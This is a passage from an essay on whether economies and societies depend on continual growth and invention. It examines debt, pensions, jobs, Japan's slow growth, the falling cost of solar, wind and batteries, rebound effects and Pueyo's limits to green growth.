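Households can cause the same leak if they keep saving the interest they receive, because others then have to keep borrowing more to replace the missing spending. *Ecological monetary economics* (Cahen-Fourot and Lavoie, 2016) presents a post-Keynesian model, in which banks create money in response to demand for loans. In this model, an economy with debt-based money and a positive interest rate can stay the same size indefinitely as long as net saving is zero, meaning that some people, such as pensioners, spend as much from their savings as others save.

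Richters and Siemoneit worked out when this happens in five post-Keynesian models. People must spend more than a certain share of their wealth each year, and that share rises with the interest rate. In the simplest case, wealth stops growing only if:

share of wealth spent each year > share of income saved × interest rate

The right-hand side is how fast wealth would grow if people lived off wages and saved the usual share of their interest. In Jackson and Victor's model, people save 17 per cent of their income and spend 3.4 per cent of their wealth each year. At 5 per cent interest the right-hand side is 0.85 per cent, so people spend four times as much of their wealth as the condition requires. The condition would fail only if the interest rate reached 20 per cent.

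Richters and Siemoneit conclude that if a stationary economy is unstable, the cause is people's decisions, not the monetary system. This is correct but incomplete, because very rich people spend only a small part of what their wealth earns, and they may not change their habits to suit a stationary economy. If they keep accumulating wealth, others have to keep borrowing, or the government has to tax some of that wealth and spend it.

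### Model economies that stand still

Jackson and Victor built a larger model of a whole economy, with households, firms, banks, a government and a central bank. Every payment leaves one account and enters another. They chose figures typical of Canada and Britain. Output is $2 trillion a year and firms owe their banks $3 trillion at 5 per cent, so they pay $150 billion a year in interest, or 7.5 per cent of output. The model economy stayed the same size year after year at loan interest rates anywhere from 0 to 15 per cent.

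They then made consumers cut their spending by 5 per cent for two years. Output dipped, recovered and fluctuated around its old level. When firms reacted more strongly to changes in demand, the swings kept growing, but the government could calm them by spending more in downturns and less in booms. The economy collapsed when the government insisted on balancing its budget straight after the shock. In another run, the economy started out growing at 2 per cent a year and settled into a stationary state after the government gradually stopped increasing its spending.

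Jackson and Victor chose starting values at which nothing was growing, so their first result shows only that such an economy is possible. The run that begins with growth is better evidence. But the model has no prices, housing market or ageing population, and trade always balances. Jackson and Victor also accept that other features of capitalism encourage growth, including firms' pursuit of higher profits and people's wish for higher incomes.

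A more recent model includes bankruptcies. In Terry-Doyle and Barrett (2025), *Implications of zero-growth economics analysed with an agent-based model*, many households, firms and banks trade with one another, and a firm closes when it runs out of money. They ran the model with output per hour rising by an average of 2 per cent a year and again with no rise. The economy without growth survived. Unemployment was lower than in the growing economy, workers received a larger share of output, and firms owed less relative to output. But inflation was higher, large firms dominated their markets, and crises were deeper and more frequent.

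The finding about crises results partly from defining a crisis as a period in which output shrinks by more than 3 per cent. An economy that usually grows by 2 per cent has to fall five points below its normal rate to count as in crisis, but a stationary economy has to fall only three. An earlier model by Barrett, which used a different definition, gave the opposite result. The newer model also leaves out the government, which might soften crises, and foreign countries, to which investors might move their money.

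### What governments owe

The argument that debt requires growth is stronger for public debt, because governments hardly ever pay it off. They issue new bonds to repay old ones, and lenders accept this as long as the debt does not keep rising relative to the economy.

Suppose output is 1,000 and the government owes 1,000 at 3 per cent interest, so it has to pay 30 a year. If output grows by 2 per cent, to 1,020, the debt can also grow to 1,020 and still be 100 per cent of GDP. The government can borrow 20 of the 30 and raise only 10 from taxes. If output does not grow, it has to raise all 30 to keep the debt at 100 per cent. The 10 or 30 is the primary surplus, the amount by which revenue exceeds all spending other than interest.

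More generally, Darvas, Huertas and colleagues (2025), in *What will it take to stabilise debt in advanced countries?*, use this equation:

next year's debt ratio = this year's ratio × (1 + r) ÷ (1 + g) − primary surplus

Here r is the interest rate and g is the growth rate, both including inflation or both excluding it. The table gives the surplus that holds debt steady at 100 per cent of GDP. A minus sign means the government can run a deficit.

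| Interest rate | 2% growth | 1% growth | No growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | −1.0% of GDP | 0 | 1.0% |
| 2% | 0 | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| 3% | 1.0% | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| 4% | 2.0% | 3.0% | 4.0% |

If growth stopped while interest stayed at 3 per cent and the government kept its surplus at 1 per cent, the debt would reach about 154 per cent of GDP after twenty years.

A surplus of 3 per cent is possible but unusual. Belgium holds the EU record, having exceeded 3 per cent in 15 of the past 45 years, and Italy and Cyprus have each done so in seven, according to Darvas and colleagues. They regard a required surplus above 3 to 3.5 per cent as a warning sign, so an economy with no growth, 3 per cent interest and this much debt would be near the limit of what governments have managed.

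Many governments are in difficulty even with growth. According to *Stabilizing Debt in Advanced Economies* (Darvas and Zettelmeyer, 2026), France and the United States each need a long-term surplus of 1.3 per cent of GDP to stabilize their debts if official growth forecasts hold. France has run a surplus that large six times in five decades. Both countries would have to improve their budgets by about 5 per cent of GDP from 2024 levels. American debt is 122 per cent of GDP, so if growth fell by two points and interest rates did not, the required surplus would rise by about 2.4 points, to nearly 4 per cent. AI might ease the problem by raising productivity, but Darvas and Zettelmeyer think it is unclear when or by how much.

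Much therefore depends on whether interest rates fall when growth does. If both fall by two points, the required surplus hardly changes. Interest rates often fall in a stagnant economy because fewer firms want to borrow, though governments benefit only gradually, as old bonds mature. In December 2025 the governments of Japan, Britain and the United States were still paying interest rates, after inflation, below their countries' growth rates, according to BNP Paribas' *Eco Perspectives*, but the gap tends to close over time. *What is required for a post-growth model?* (2025) warns of a worse combination, in which an end to growth brings inflation and the central bank raises interest rates in response.

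In *Public debt and the post-growth challenge*, Jackson and Jackson (2025) accept that a government without growth may have to choose between cutting its budget and letting its debt spiral. They think stabilising the debt will be hard at any rate of growth, and recommend more flexible monetary and fiscal policy.

Paying a surplus of 3 per cent of GDP to bondholders does not make a country poorer if its own citizens hold the bonds. It moves money from taxpayers to savers, who can spend it, just as the bank's owners spent the baker's interest. Whether voters would put up with this for decades is a political question. Greece had a surplus of 4 per cent in 2024, after adjusting for the business cycle, but only after financial markets and foreign lenders had forced it through a long and painful programme.

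### Pensions and share prices

Pensions create a similar strain. In a pay-as-you-go scheme, today's workers pay today's pensioners. If there are three workers for each pensioner and a pension is half the average wage, each worker must contribute about 17 per cent of pay. If ageing reduces the ratio to two workers per pensioner, the contribution rises to 25 per cent. Without growth, a worker who earns 100 would take home 75 instead of 83.

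Growth lowers the share of pay that workers contribute only if pensions fall behind wages. If pensions rise with wages, the share stays the same but becomes easier to bear. After thirty years of wage growth at 1.5 per cent a year, the worker earns 156 and takes home 117. If the pension stays at 50, two workers can support a pensioner with 16 per cent of their pay, but the pensioner then lives on a third of a wage instead of half.

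Driouich and Kallis (2025), in *Sustaining power through economic growth*, distinguish a growth dependence from a growth imperative. A growth dependence comes from a particular bargain between social groups, such as who pays for pensions, and a different bargain can remove it. Raising pension contributions might drive companies abroad, for instance, but a government could reduce that risk by limiting the movement of capital. They reserve "imperative" for a need for growth that comes from capitalism itself and that no such bargain can remove for good.

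Savers who rely on shares have a different problem, because share prices include the profits that investors expect from future growth. A share that pays a dividend of 4 is worth 4 ÷ (0.06 − 0.02), or 100, if investors want a return of 6 per cent and expect dividends to grow by 2 per cent a year. If they stop expecting growth, it is worth 4 ÷ 0.06, or about 67. But a company that has stopped expanding can pay out profit that it used to reinvest. If it was earning 6 and reinvesting 2, it can now pay a dividend of 6, and the share is still worth 100. The loss is therefore between nothing and a third, depending on how much of the growth came from reinvested profit. Any loss would hurt pension funds but would happen only once.

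### Jobs

*Fear of stagnation?* (Richters and Siemoneit, 2017) reviews the alleged growth imperatives and concludes that governments depend on full employment more than on growth. When people lose their jobs, the state loses income tax and social insurance contributions and has to pay benefits. Politicians promote growth because they know of no other reliable way to create jobs.

The hours of work an economy needs equal its output divided by its output per hour. If output per hour rises by 2 per cent a year, it is 22 per cent higher after ten years. If total output has not changed, the hours needed have fallen by 18 per cent (1 ÷ 1.22 ≈ 0.82). If all workers shared the cut equally, a five-day week would shrink to about four days, and weekly pay could stay the same because each hour produced more. If the working week stayed the same, nearly one worker in five would lose their job.

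Rich countries have shared out work before by cutting hours, from around 3,000 a year per worker in 1870 to between about 1,300 and 1,800 today. But hours fell by only roughly half a per cent a year, while output rose enormously. An economy with no growth in output and 2 per cent productivity growth would have to cut hours about four times as fast to keep the same number of people employed. The cuts would also be uneven, because a machine can double a factory's output per hour while a nurse still needs as long as before to wash a patient.

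*The Structure Agency Relation of Growth Imperative Hypotheses in a Credit Economy* attributes the same pressure to people's saving habits. In its account, these habits keep interest rates too high for everyone who wants a job to have one, and the resulting unemployment creates a political need for growth.

The jobs problem differs from the debt problem in that invention causes the need for growth. If output per hour did not rise, a flat economy would still need the same number of hours. Richters and Siemoneit trace the pressure to competition between firms over new techniques. A firm that replaces expensive labour with machines and cheap energy can undercut its rivals, who then have to invest as well or go out of business, much like Cochrane's farmers. Competition without new techniques does not have this effect. As the economist Philip Lawn put it, the law of survival is "profit or die",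 and a firm can make a profit every year without growing if its owners spend the profit.

### Japan since 1990

Japan is the closest thing to a test. Share and land prices crashed after 1989, and since then the economy has grown by an average of a little under 1 per cent a year after inflation. Debts are owed in yen, without adjustment for inflation, and by that measure output was about the same in 2012 as in 1992.

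Japan's economy did not collapse. Unemployment rose from about 2 per cent in 1991 to more than 5 per cent in 2002, but it was back below 3 per cent before the pandemic. Average hours per worker fell by about a fifth between 1990 and the early 2020s, partly because the legal working week became shorter and partly because companies hired more part-time and temporary staff, whose share of employees rose from about a fifth to more than a third. So Japan shared out the work, but many younger workers got insecure, badly paid jobs. Pension contributions rose from 13.6 per cent of pay in 2004 to 18.3 per cent in 2017. The main share index did not pass its 1989 peak until 2024.

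Japan's public debt has risen by far the most, from under 70 per cent of GDP in 1990 to well over 200 per cent now. After the crash, companies paid off debts instead of borrowing, and households kept saving, so the government borrowed and spent the money they were not spending. This unspent money is the leak that Richters and Siemoneit describe. The debt has been bearable because interest rates fell close to zero and the central bank bought about half of the government's bonds. If interest were 3 per cent with no growth, a debt of 230 per cent of GDP would need a primary surplus of about 7 per cent of GDP, twice what Darvas and colleagues regard as a red flag.

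Japan also differs from Terry-Doyle and Barrett's model economy, in which inflation is higher without growth. Japanese prices were flat or falling for most of the fifteen years after 1998. In the model, inflation roughly equals wage growth minus growth in output per hour, and Japanese wages barely rose.

Japan, a rich country with large interest-bearing debts, has lived with very slow growth for a generation. But this is not evidence of what would happen at zero growth, because Japanese workers kept becoming more productive. Output per person of working age grew about as fast as in the United States between 1998 and 2019, and much of the overall slowdown came from an ageing population. Japan could also sell its cars and machines to countries that were still growing.

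The effects might be different if all the rich countries stopped growing together. Leoni, Jackson and Jackson (2026), in *Post-growth and the North-South divide*, simulated this by steadily cutting the rich region's use of resources, including imported ones, while the poor region kept growing. The poor region's currency fell, its public debt rose and it could no longer meet its foreign payments. These problems came from lost export sales, not interest, so they would not force the rich region to grow, but they are a serious drawback of stopping.

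### From growth to invention

Debt creates a need for invention only if growth depends on invention. An economy can also grow by adding workers, hours or machines. But in most rich countries the working-age population is growing slowly or shrinking, and hours per worker have been falling. Each extra machine of the same kind adds less output than the last, since a second keyboard doesn't help a typist type faster. Growth per head in rich countries therefore comes mostly from higher productivity, which in the long run depends on new techniques.

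Some economists think new ideas contribute less to growth than this suggests. Richters and Siemoneit cite work by Robert Ayres, Reiner Kümmel and others, who found that energy use accounts for most of the growth that economists usually attribute to technical progress. If so, an economy that had to grow would need plentiful energy as well as new ideas. A poorer country can also grow for decades by adopting techniques invented elsewhere, as Japan did after the Second World War. This takes innovation but little invention, though countries that already use the best techniques have nobody to copy.

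Debt does not require ever-faster invention either. In the debt equation, a constant growth rate is enough to keep the ratio of debt to GDP steady, even if the government never balances its budget. Suppose a government always spends 3 per cent of GDP more than it collects, before interest, and pays 3 per cent interest. With debt at 100 per cent of GDP, it needs growth of about 6 per cent to stop the ratio rising. At 200 per cent it needs about 4.5 per cent, and as debt grows further, the growth it needs falls towards the interest rate. This would change if nervous lenders demanded higher interest, but the government would then need to restore their confidence far sooner than new inventions could help.

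Debt therefore supports at most the upkeep claim, because it can make a steady rate of innovation necessary but not a rising one. But if Bloom and colleagues are right, a country that depended on growth to pay its debts would need ever more researchers to keep that rate steady. It could also reduce its debt, as Greece did in 2012 when private lenders agreed to give up more than half of what it owed them.

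## Do cheaper solar and wind power break the cycle?

The best reply to the treadmill critique is that some inventions make later problems easier to solve. Solar power is the usual example, because electricity from a new solar farm costs 89 per cent less than it did in 2010. If such a technology cuts the effort needed per unit of problem by 20 per cent each round, total effort shrinks even at a follow-on ratio of 1.2, because 1.2 × 0.8 is 0.96.

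Solar and wind power also create problems. They need storage, power lines and metals, and cheap energy may lead people to use more of it. They break the cycle only if these problems are smaller than the ones fossil fuels cause, or are getting cheaper to solve.

### How a learning curve works

In 1936 the American aircraft engineer Theodore Wright reported that the labour needed to build an aeroplane fell by about 20 per cent each time the total number built doubled. Many other products follow the same pattern, which economists call a learning curve:

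C = C₀ × (Q ÷ Q₀)^(−b)

Q is the number of units that manufacturers have ever made, C is the cost of a unit, and C₀ and Q₀ are the starting values. The exponent b sets how fast the cost falls. Each doubling of Q multiplies the cost by 2^(−b), so:

learning rate = 1 − 2^(−b)

If b is 0.32, the learning rate is 20 per cent. A product that starts at $100 then costs $80 after one doubling, $64 after two and about $11 after ten, a fall of 89 per cent. But by then manufacturers have made 1,024 times as many units as at the start.

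*Renewable power generation costs in 2025* (Dardour, Ayres and Zamora, 2026), a report for the International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA), estimates learning rates for the cost of building solar and wind farms. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) reports that production of lithium-ion batteries grew by 30 per cent a year between 1995 and 2018 while their costs fell by 12 per cent a year. At those rates, production doubles every 2.6 years and costs fall by about 29 per cent with each doubling.

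| Product | Learning rate | b | Cost after five doublings, starting at $100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar farms | 34% | 0.60 | $13 |
| Lithium-ion batteries | 29% | 0.49 | $18 |
| Onshore wind farms | 25% | 0.42 | $24 |
| Aircraft labour, 1936 | 20% | 0.32 | $33 |

These rates are approximate. Solar estimates for individual regions range from 15 per cent in Brazil to 49 per cent in Europe. A learning curve also does not prove that making more panels lowers their cost, because costs may fall for other reasons, such as public research, and lower prices also raise sales. But the curves do predict costs well. Way and colleagues use a forecasting method that researchers had tested on 50 technologies by making about 6,000 forecasts, each using only data from before the forecast period. The errors were about as large as the method predicted, for forecasts up to twenty years ahead.

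Learning by doing has a treadmill of its own, because each further cost cut of the same percentage requires another doubling of cumulative production. The world had 2,392 gigawatts of solar capacity at the end of 2025, including 511 added that year. At that pace, the next doubling would take under five years, but the one after it would take more than nine. For costs to keep falling by the same percentage each year, production has to grow exponentially, much as steady economic growth seems to need ever more researchers. But people buy solar panels for the electricity, so their purchases pay for the extra production.

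### What solar, wind and batteries cost now

Analysts compare power sources by their levelised cost, which is the lifetime cost of a plant divided by the electricity it produces. Dardour and colleagues give these global averages for new plants in 2025:

| Technology | Cost | Change since 2010 | Added in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar | $44 per megawatt-hour | −89% | 511 GW |
| Onshore wind | $33 per megawatt-hour | −71% | 150 GW |
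| Offshore wind | $78 per megawatt-hour | −63% | about 10 GW |
| Grid batteries | $140 per kilowatt-hour of storage | −95% | about 110 GW |

More than 90 per cent of the large renewable projects that opened in 2025 produced power more cheaply than the cheapest new fossil-fuel plant could have. Fossil power has also become more expensive. A shortage of gas turbines, partly due to demand from data centres, has roughly doubled the cost of building an efficient gas power station.

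The averages understate costs in the rest of the world, because China builds most of the new capacity and builds it cheaply. Excluding China, solar power costs an average of $55 per megawatt-hour and onshore wind $51. Solar power got no cheaper in 2025, because higher financing costs and slightly lower output offset a fall of about 6 per cent in the cost of building a solar farm. Part of the earlier fall in the cost of solar power may not last. Solar panel prices dropped by about two-thirds between 2022 and 2024, mainly because Chinese manufacturers had built so many factories that they were selling at close to cost.

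Dardour and colleagues therefore expect costs to fall more slowly. They project that the cost of building a solar farm will fall by about 47 per cent between 2025 and 2035, after an 88 per cent fall since 2010, and that onshore wind farms will become about 19 per cent cheaper. Deployment should continue to grow. In October 2025 the International Energy Agency (IEA) forecast that countries would add almost 4,600 gigawatts of renewable capacity between 2025 and 2030, most of it solar.

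### Why fuel did not get cheaper

Coal, oil and gas cost about as much today, after inflation, as they did 140 years ago. Way and colleagues explain that engineers have become far better at finding and extracting fuel, but miners and drillers use up the easy deposits first, so each improvement has mostly offset the added cost of reaching worse ones. The researchers call this "running-to-stand-still", and it illustrates the upkeep claim as clearly as the breeding of disease-resistant wheat does.

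Using sunlight and wind does not deplete them, so improvements in manufacturing lower the price of power instead of making up for a shrinking resource. Good sites can still run out, and developers tend to use the windiest places first, but so far better turbines have more than made up for this. New onshore wind farms produced 27 per cent of their theoretical maximum output in 2010 and 36 per cent in 2025.

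A solar or wind farm also needs no fuel once it is running, so its owner does not depend on miners to keep finding more fuel. Early in 2026 the Strait of Hormuz closed and fuel prices jumped, but the running costs of existing solar farms hardly changed.

### A forecast from 2022

Way and colleagues used learning curves to compare possible futures for the world's energy. In their Fast Transition scenario, solar, wind, batteries and electrolysers (machines that use electricity to make hydrogen) replace fossil fuels by around 2050. They estimated that this had an 80 per cent chance of costing less than continuing with fossil fuels, even without counting the harm from climate change. The expected saving was between $5 trillion and $12 trillion, depending on how much weight they gave to costs far in the future.

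They forecast what the technologies would cost if people deployed them on this scale, but did not predict that people would. Since then, the technologies have grown at very different speeds.

- **Solar** is growing fast. Ember's *Global Electricity Review 2026* (2026) reports that solar generation rose from 1,333 terawatt-hours in 2022 to 2,778 in 2025, or about 28 per cent a year. That is slower than its average of 44 per cent over the previous thirty years, but the Fast Transition also assumed some slowing.
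- **Batteries** are doing at least as well. Companies installed 46 per cent more battery storage in 2025 than in 2024.
- **Wind** is well behind. Ember's figures imply that wind generation grew by about 8 per cent in 2025, compared with a long-run average of 23 per cent.
- **Electrolysers** have barely started. The world had only about 2 gigawatts of them at the end of 2024, by the IEA's count.

The cost of solar power is falling about as fast as Way and colleagues expected, or faster. They put the cost in 2050 at between $2 and $40 per megawatt-hour, with 95 per cent confidence. New solar farms in India and China already produce power for $35 and $36. But a fast transition also requires people to stop burning fossil fuels, and that has hardly begun. Fossil-fuel generation fell by 0.2 per cent in 2025. According to *Clean energy pushes fossil-fuel power into reverse for ‘first time ever’*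 (Lempriere, 2026), this was the first fall caused by the growth of clean power rather than by an economic crisis or another one-off event.

### Carbon capture

Hornigold pointed out in 2017 that scenarios for limiting climate change relied on carbon capture, which traps carbon dioxide from chimneys or the air and buries it. In this case, society was counting on an invention it did not yet have at the necessary scale.

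Carbon capture has made little progress since then. According to the IEA, plants in early 2025 could capture about 50 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, roughly 0.13 per cent of emissions from fossil fuels. Companies use much of what they capture to push more oil out of the ground. Way and colleagues found that the cost of carbon capture had not fallen in fifty years of commercial use.

Dardour and colleagues estimate that renewable power avoided 8.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2025, compared with generating the same electricity from coal and gas. Solar and wind supply about half of all renewable electricity, so they avoided very roughly 4 billion tonnes, some eighty times as much as carbon capture could.

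The old scenarios relied so heavily on carbon capture partly because modellers expected solar power to stay expensive. Way and colleagues examined 2,905 projections by nine modelling teams of how fast the cost of building solar farms would fall between 2010 and 2020. The projections averaged 2.6 per cent a year, and none reached 6 per cent. The cost actually fell by 15 per cent a year.

So Hornigold was right to doubt carbon capture, but the world turned out to need less of it than the scenarios suggested. It probably still needs some. The Global Carbon Project, which estimates emissions each year, calculated that from the start of 2026 people could emit only about 170 billion more tonnes of carbon dioxide and keep an even chance of holding warming to 1.5°C. That is about four years of emissions at the current rate. If warming passes 1.5°C, cheap solar power can stop it rising further, but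 lowering it again would require removing carbon dioxide from the air.

### Nights and windless weeks

The most serious practical objection to solar and wind power is that they stop when it is dark or calm. Their cost per megawatt-hour leaves out the cost of filling the gaps, which is often larger than the cost of the power itself. Saudi Arabia recently received a bid to supply solar power for $12.90 per megawatt-hour. At Al Dhafra in the United Arab Emirates, developers are combining 5.2 gigawatts of solar panels with enough batteries to supply 1 gigawatt around the clock, which will cost about $70 per megawatt-hour.

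But filling the gaps is becoming cheaper. Dardour and colleagues report that at sunny sites, solar power with enough storage to be available 95 per cent of the time cost more than $100 per megawatt-hour in 2020 and $54 to $82 in 2025. They expect a further fall of about 40 per cent by 2035. New gas plants produce power for $50 to $60 where gas is cheap and for nearly $100 in Germany, Italy and Japan. Solar power with batteries can already compete with gas in many sunny places, but Germany and Japan, where gas is expensive, are not especially sunny.

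Ember calculates that the batteries installed in 2025 could move 14 per cent of that year's new solar output from midday to other hours. In Chile and Australia the figure was over 50 per cent.

Batteries suit gaps of a few hours, but a calm, dark fortnight in a northern winter needs another source of backup. Way and colleagues assumed that hydrogen and fuels made from it would supply a month of backup for the power grid every year. This depends on electrolysers, the technology that is furthest behind. Until they become cheap, northern countries will probably keep gas plants for such weeks, which would leave a small share of emissions that is hard to eliminate.

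Longer and stronger power lines cost money too. Way and colleagues put spending on electricity networks in 2050 at $670 billion a year in the Fast Transition and $530 billion if the world kept using fossil fuels. The extra $140 billion is less than the saving on energy, so the whole system would cost about $5.9 trillion a year instead of $6.3 trillion. They assumed that building a given amount of network would never get cheaper.

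The main obstacle in poorer countries is often finance. IRENA warned in *91% of New Renewable Projects Now Cheaper Than Fossil Fuels Alternatives* (2025) of growing difficulties with both finance and grids. Interest rates matter greatly because the owner of a solar farm pays nearly all the costs at the start. Dardour and colleagues estimate that capital for such projects costs about 3 per cent a year, after inflation, in the United States and over 10 per cent in the riskiest countries, where cheaper loans would help more than better panels.

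### Metals and old panels

Panels, turbines and batteries need copper, lithium, silicon and other minerals. The IEA estimated in 2021 that clean energy would need up to 43 million tonnes of minerals a year by 2040, about six times as much as in 2020. The world now mines about 9 billion tonnes of coal a year. This comparison favours clean energy because it leaves out the large amount of rock that miners dig up for each tonne of copper. But the metal in a battery lasts for years and recyclers can then recover most of it, while a power station can burn its coal only once.

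Waste from old solar panels will total about 78 million tonnes by 2050, according to a 2016 estimate by IRENA and the IEA. Newer estimates are higher because people have installed many more panels. Even so, the world mines 78 million tonnes of coal in a little over three days.

The damage from mining falls on particular places, as in Grunwald's example of the mines in Congo, and a global total does not show where. Some of this damage has proved avoidable. About 94 per cent of new grid batteries now use lithium iron phosphate, which contains no cobalt or nickel. Manufacturers are also starting to sell sodium batteries, which rising lithium prices have made more attractive. These substitutes are inventions that solve a problem caused by an earlier invention, as the treadmill critique predicts, but they have made the problem smaller.

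### Jevons and the rebound effect

The English economist William Stanley Jevons argued in *The Coal Question* (1865) that more efficient engines would increase coal use. Scottish ironmakers had cut the coal they needed per tonne of iron by more than two-thirds, but cheaper iron sold so well that their total coal use rose tenfold between 1830 and 1863.

Economists call this the rebound effect, and measure it as the share of the expected saving that is lost to extra use. Suppose a driver uses 1,000 litres of petrol a year and buys a car that needs 20 per cent less per kilometre. The expected saving is 200 litres. If cheaper driving leads the driver to travel 5 per cent farther, the car uses 840 litres and saves only 160, so the rebound is 20 per cent. In Jevons's case it was far above 100 per cent.

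Modern estimates are lower. A 2007 review by the UK Energy Research Centre found that people in rich countries usually cancel less than 30 per cent of the energy saving from efficiency by using more of the same service, such as heating or driving. The total effect is larger, because people spend the money they save on other things that take energy, and cheap energy helps the economy grow. Paul Brockway, Steve Sorrell and colleagues concluded in a 2021 review that the total effect may cancel more than half of the saving. On these estimates, efficiency still saves energy, but much less than engineers' calculations suggest.

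Rebound does less harm when the cheap energy is clean. If a family with solar panels runs its air conditioning longer, the extra electricity causes little pollution. Way and colleagues call rebound from cheap clean energy a "good problem" because it would also raise living standards. They found that the Fast Transition remained the better choice even if energy demand grew by 3 per cent a year instead of 2.

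Cheaper solar and wind power does not break the cycle if people use it on top of fossil fuels, as they largely have so far. According to Carbon Brief's *Six charts show how clean power was world's largest source of new energy in 2025*, wind and solar power expanded fivefold over the past decade, while coal use rose by 6 per cent, oil use by 9 per cent and gas use by 21 per cent. In 2025, however, wind and solar covered 99 per cent of the growth in electricity demand. If they keep growing faster than demand, the extra power has to replace fossil fuels.

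### Are emissions still rising?

Economists call it relative decoupling when emissions grow more slowly than the economy, and absolute decoupling when emissions fall while the economy grows. The world has achieved only relative decoupling. Since 1990, global output has more than doubled, while carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels and cement have risen by about two-thirds. The Global Carbon Project estimated these emissions at a record 38.1 billion tonnes in 2025, about 1 per cent more than in 2024.

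Some countries have achieved absolute decoupling, meaning their emissions fell while their economies grew. The Global Carbon Project lists 35 that did so over the past decade, and they produce about 27 per cent of the world's emissions. Britain has halved its emissions since 1990. Rich countries can lower their reported emissions by importing goods made abroad, but Britain's emissions have fallen since the mid-2000s even with those imports included.

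Carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries and accumulates, so warming will continue until emissions are close to zero, even if they slow before then. Solar and wind have so far slowed the growth of the problem but have not started to shrink it.

### Pueyo's limit

The ecological economist Salvador Pueyo thinks absolute decoupling cannot last, however good the technology. Pueyo (2019), in *Limits to green growth and the dynamics of innovation*, looks at exergy, the part of energy that can do useful work, instead of emissions. Like Way and colleagues, Pueyo uses learning curves, but reaches the opposite conclusion.

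Suppose that industry learns to use less energy per unit of output, with b at about one-third, as Wright found for aircraft labour. If output grows by 2.5 per cent a year, cumulative output eventually grows at the same rate, and learning cuts the energy needed per unit by about 0.8 per cent a year, a third of that rate. Total energy use still rises by 1.7 per cent a year. Learning alone would reduce it only if b were above 1, meaning that each doubling of cumulative output cut the energy per unit by more than half. Nearly all industry-wide estimates of b are far lower.

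Pueyo adds progress that does not depend on production, such as the results of public research, at 1 per cent a year. Energy use then falls only if economic growth stays below a threshold, which is at most 1.5 per cent a year.

Physics also limits efficiency, because heating a tonne of steel or lifting a load takes a minimum amount of energy, whatever the machine. In Pueyo's main example, efficiency can cut energy use per unit by at most 80 per cent, so a perfectly efficient economy could make five times as much with the same energy. At 2.5 per cent annual growth, output is five times as large after 64 years. After that, energy use must exceed its starting level even if every machine is perfectly efficient.

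To keep energy use level until then, research would have to bring ever-faster gains. By my calculation from Pueyo's formula, the required rate is just under 1 per cent a year at the start, over 4 per cent after 40 years and 23 per cent after 60, and it becomes infinite in the 64th year. This is a finite-time singularity like the one in the equation for cities, but in the pace of invention.

| Growth of output per year | Energy use after 50 years | When even perfect efficiency is not enough |
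|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | up 56% | 64 years |
| 1% | down 21% | 161 years |
| 0 | down 50% | never |
| −1% | down 69% | never |

The logic is sound, and this is the best argument in the debate for the runaway claim. But the need it describes comes from growth, not from the side effects of inventions, and it disappears if output levels off. The 20 per cent floor is only an example, and Pueyo says its true value is hard to estimate. The model also assumes a constant mix of goods, although richer people tend to spend more of their income on services, which take less energy.

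The harm done by using energy depends on its source, so Pueyo's deadline matters less if the energy comes from the sun. Pueyo replies that solar farms need land, which is also limited. That is true, but the limit is a long way off. If solar farms produce an average of 10 watts per square metre, they could supply all the world's present electricity from about 360,000 square kilometres, roughly the area of Germany or a quarter of one per cent of the world's land. If demand grew by 2 per cent a year and panels never improved, solar farms would cover all the land on Earth after about 300 years. Growth in energy use cannot continue forever, but people would have centuries rather than decades to stop it.

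### How many problems are like this one?

Solar power is a clear counterexample to the claim that every solution makes things worse. It replaces fossil fuels, which kill people through air pollution and heat the planet, and its own problems are smaller. Storage, the most expensive of them, is getting cheaper about as fast as solar panels did.

But solar power is unusual. Way and colleagues estimate that for the vast majority of technologies, costs after inflation have stayed roughly constant. Solar panels, batteries and computer chips belong to a small group that has improved quickly for decades, while nuclear power has become more expensive. Studies of learning curves suggest that falling costs are more common, and Pueyo cites a review of 331 of them that found learning nearly everywhere. But researchers are more likely to draw a curve for a product that has become cheaper.

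Even for climate change, solar and wind solve only part of the problem. Electricity makes up about a fifth of the energy people use, and solar and wind supply about 17 per cent of that electricity. Electric cars and heat pumps can let them supply much of the other four-fifths. But none of these technologies cuts the nitrous oxide from fertilised fields or the carbon dioxide that limestone releases when factories turn it into cement.

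Unlike solar panels, antibiotics become less useful the more people take them, because bacteria evolve resistance. Making the old drugs more cheaply would not solve this problem.

It would help to know in advance which problems have a solution like solar power. One theory is that small, identical products improve fastest, because factories make millions of them and can test changes quickly. Way and colleagues found some support for this, but it explains only a small part of the difference between technologies. In the 1970s, when solar panels were a costly way to power satellites and nuclear power was spreading fast, few people would have guessed that solar would be the one to become cheap.

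## Could a society stop accelerating without losing what it has?

Getting off the treadmill could mean three things. Output could stop growing, as it almost did in Japan. People could stop inventing and keep using the techniques they have. Or they could keep inventing at a steady rate without trying to speed up.

The consequences depend heavily on what stops. If output stops growing, people can still replace old techniques with better ones, although governments would struggle with debts and pensions. A steady rate of invention is enough if old solutions also fail at a steady rate. Stopping invention altogether is more dangerous, but how dangerous depends on which solutions would fail.

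### What lasts without new inventions

Much of what separates modern life from life in 1800 needs only upkeep. If water pipes last a hundred years, a city has to replace 1 per cent of them every year, but nobody has to invent a new kind of pipe. Measles vaccines descended from a strain collected in 1954 still work because the virus changes so little in the ways that matter for immunity. Other achievements decay because the problem adapts or a resource runs down.

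| Achievement | What people must keep doing | If invention stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Clean water | Replace pipes, treat the water | Nothing lost |
| Measles vaccine | Vaccinate each generation | Nothing lost |
| Influenza vaccine | Update the strains by a known method | Little lost |
| Metals | Mine poorer ores or recycle more | Costs rise slowly |
| Nitrogen fertiliser | Find natural gas or another source of hydrogen | Costs rise once cheap gas runs short |
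| Disease-resistant wheat | Breed new varieties | Harvests fall as fungi adapt |
| Antibiotics | Develop new drugs, use old ones sparingly | Infections become harder to treat |

Because the influenza virus changes constantly, the World Health Organization reviews the vaccine's strains twice a year. Manufacturers follow much the same procedure each time, so the work is closer to maintenance than to invention, and it can go on indefinitely at a steady cost. Wheat and antibiotics are harder, because nobody has a reliable method for finding the next source of disease resistance in wheat or the next class of antibiotics.

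### Daly's steady state

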